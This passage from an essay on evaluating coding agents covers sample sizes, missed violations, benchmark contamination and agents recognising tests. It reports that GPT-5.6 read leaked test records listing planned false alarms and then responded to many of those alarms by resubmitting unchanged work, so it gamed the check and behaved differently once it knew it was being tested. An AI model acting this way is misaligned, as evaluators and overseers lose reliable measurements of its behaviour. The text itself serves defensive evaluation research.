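| The same, with a checker that catches only 80% of violations | 186 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if no violations appear | 299 |
| Distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% rate (80% power, 5% significance) | About 1,140 per agent |

These numbers apply to each domain separately. They also assume that runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same task aren't. Suppose the agent always breaks the constraint in 2% of tasks and never in the rest. An evaluation with 150 different tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one task where the agent breaks it, but an evaluation that runs 15 tasks ten times each has only a 26% chance.

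Real failures seem to cluster this way. When two models in BOBA-Bench both failed somewhere in the same chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. Adding new tasks from new projects is therefore more useful than running extra attempts at old ones.

A team needs fewer runs if it samples risky tasks more heavily. If 10% of ordinary tasks handle credentials and nearly all leaks occur there, a 2% overall leak rate means a rate of about 20% in that group, and 14 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing a leak. The team can then estimate the overall rate by multiplying the group's rate by its share of real work. The estimate will be too low if the team has misjudged where leaks occur.

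### Nobody can test for everything

The list of possible constraints is endless, so no set of checkers can cover them all, and a good score may only mean that the damage occurred elsewhere. But an evaluation can still test a random sample of constraints from code reviews, incident reports and company policies to estimate how often agents break constraints of those kinds, just as a poll can estimate public opinion without interviewing every voter.

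Evaluators can also estimate how many violations the reviewers missed. Suppose two people independently examine the same 200 patches. One finds 20 violations, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second person found half of the first person's violations, so the second person's 15 are probably about half of the total, or 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five that neither noticed. This method underestimates the total if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of violations. Two security engineers may both overlook an unlabelled button, so the reviewers should have different backgrounds.

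Permanently hidden domains are the best remaining answer, because they measure how agents handle requirements that their developers did not prepare them for. They too are only a sample, which can't include domains that no evaluator has considered.

### Published constraints become training targets

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. This isn't entirely bad, since an agent that has learned never to put a password in a log is a better agent. But the score becomes misleading when people still treat it as evidence of how the agent handles constraints the benchmark doesn't test.

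Evaluators can test separately for memorised solutions. Cuadron and Gupta showed each model the first 40% of a block of changed code and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the rest almost exactly in 19.2% of the benchmark's blocks. It did not complete more chains in the projects it remembered, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −17.6 to +7.9 points, so a moderate advantage is possible.

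Cuadron and Gupta have published all the hidden tests so that others can reproduce their results, which also makes the tests available for training. Evaluators could avoid choosing between openness and secrecy by releasing each set of tasks when they retire it and using fresh ones for new models. If scores on the old set rise while scores on the fresh set don't, the agents have probably learned the old tasks. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult, which evaluators can check by running an older model on both.

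### Models may recognise a test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may take more care than it would in ordinary use. An accident during the BOBA-Bench experiments shows that information about a test can greatly change an agent's behavior. In the first run of the false-alarm trial, the researchers left their records, including the schedule of false alarms, in a folder that the agents could read. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts, and it responded to 11.3% of false alarms by resubmitting its work unchanged. That rate was only 1.2% in the first-run attempts where it had not opened the files, and 1.4% after the researchers moved the records out of reach.

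The overall completion rates changed by at most 7 points, so a researcher who looked only at those rates could easily have missed the leak. GPT-5.6 found written records in this case, which is easier than recognising a test from its style. With the records sealed off, a task can still look artificial because the project is tiny, the bug is too tidy or the request mentions a rule that no user would bother to state.

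Making tasks more realistic helps, but evaluators can't be sure they have removed every clue that a task is a test. Running the hidden checks on real work is more convincing, because there is no test for the agents to recognise. A company could take a random sample of the patches its agents submit each month and run licence, security and accessibility checks on them afterwards, without returning the results to the agents. If violations are much more common in these patches than in evaluation tasks of similar difficulty, the evaluation is too optimistic, whether because agents recognise it or for some other reason.

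Such a sample can't replace the evaluation, because a company shouldn't wait for an agent to delete a live database to learn how often that happens. Evaluators still have to test dangerous actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. They can then compare runs in which the agent appears to suspect it is being tested with runs in which it doesn't, although an agent may suspect this without writing it down.
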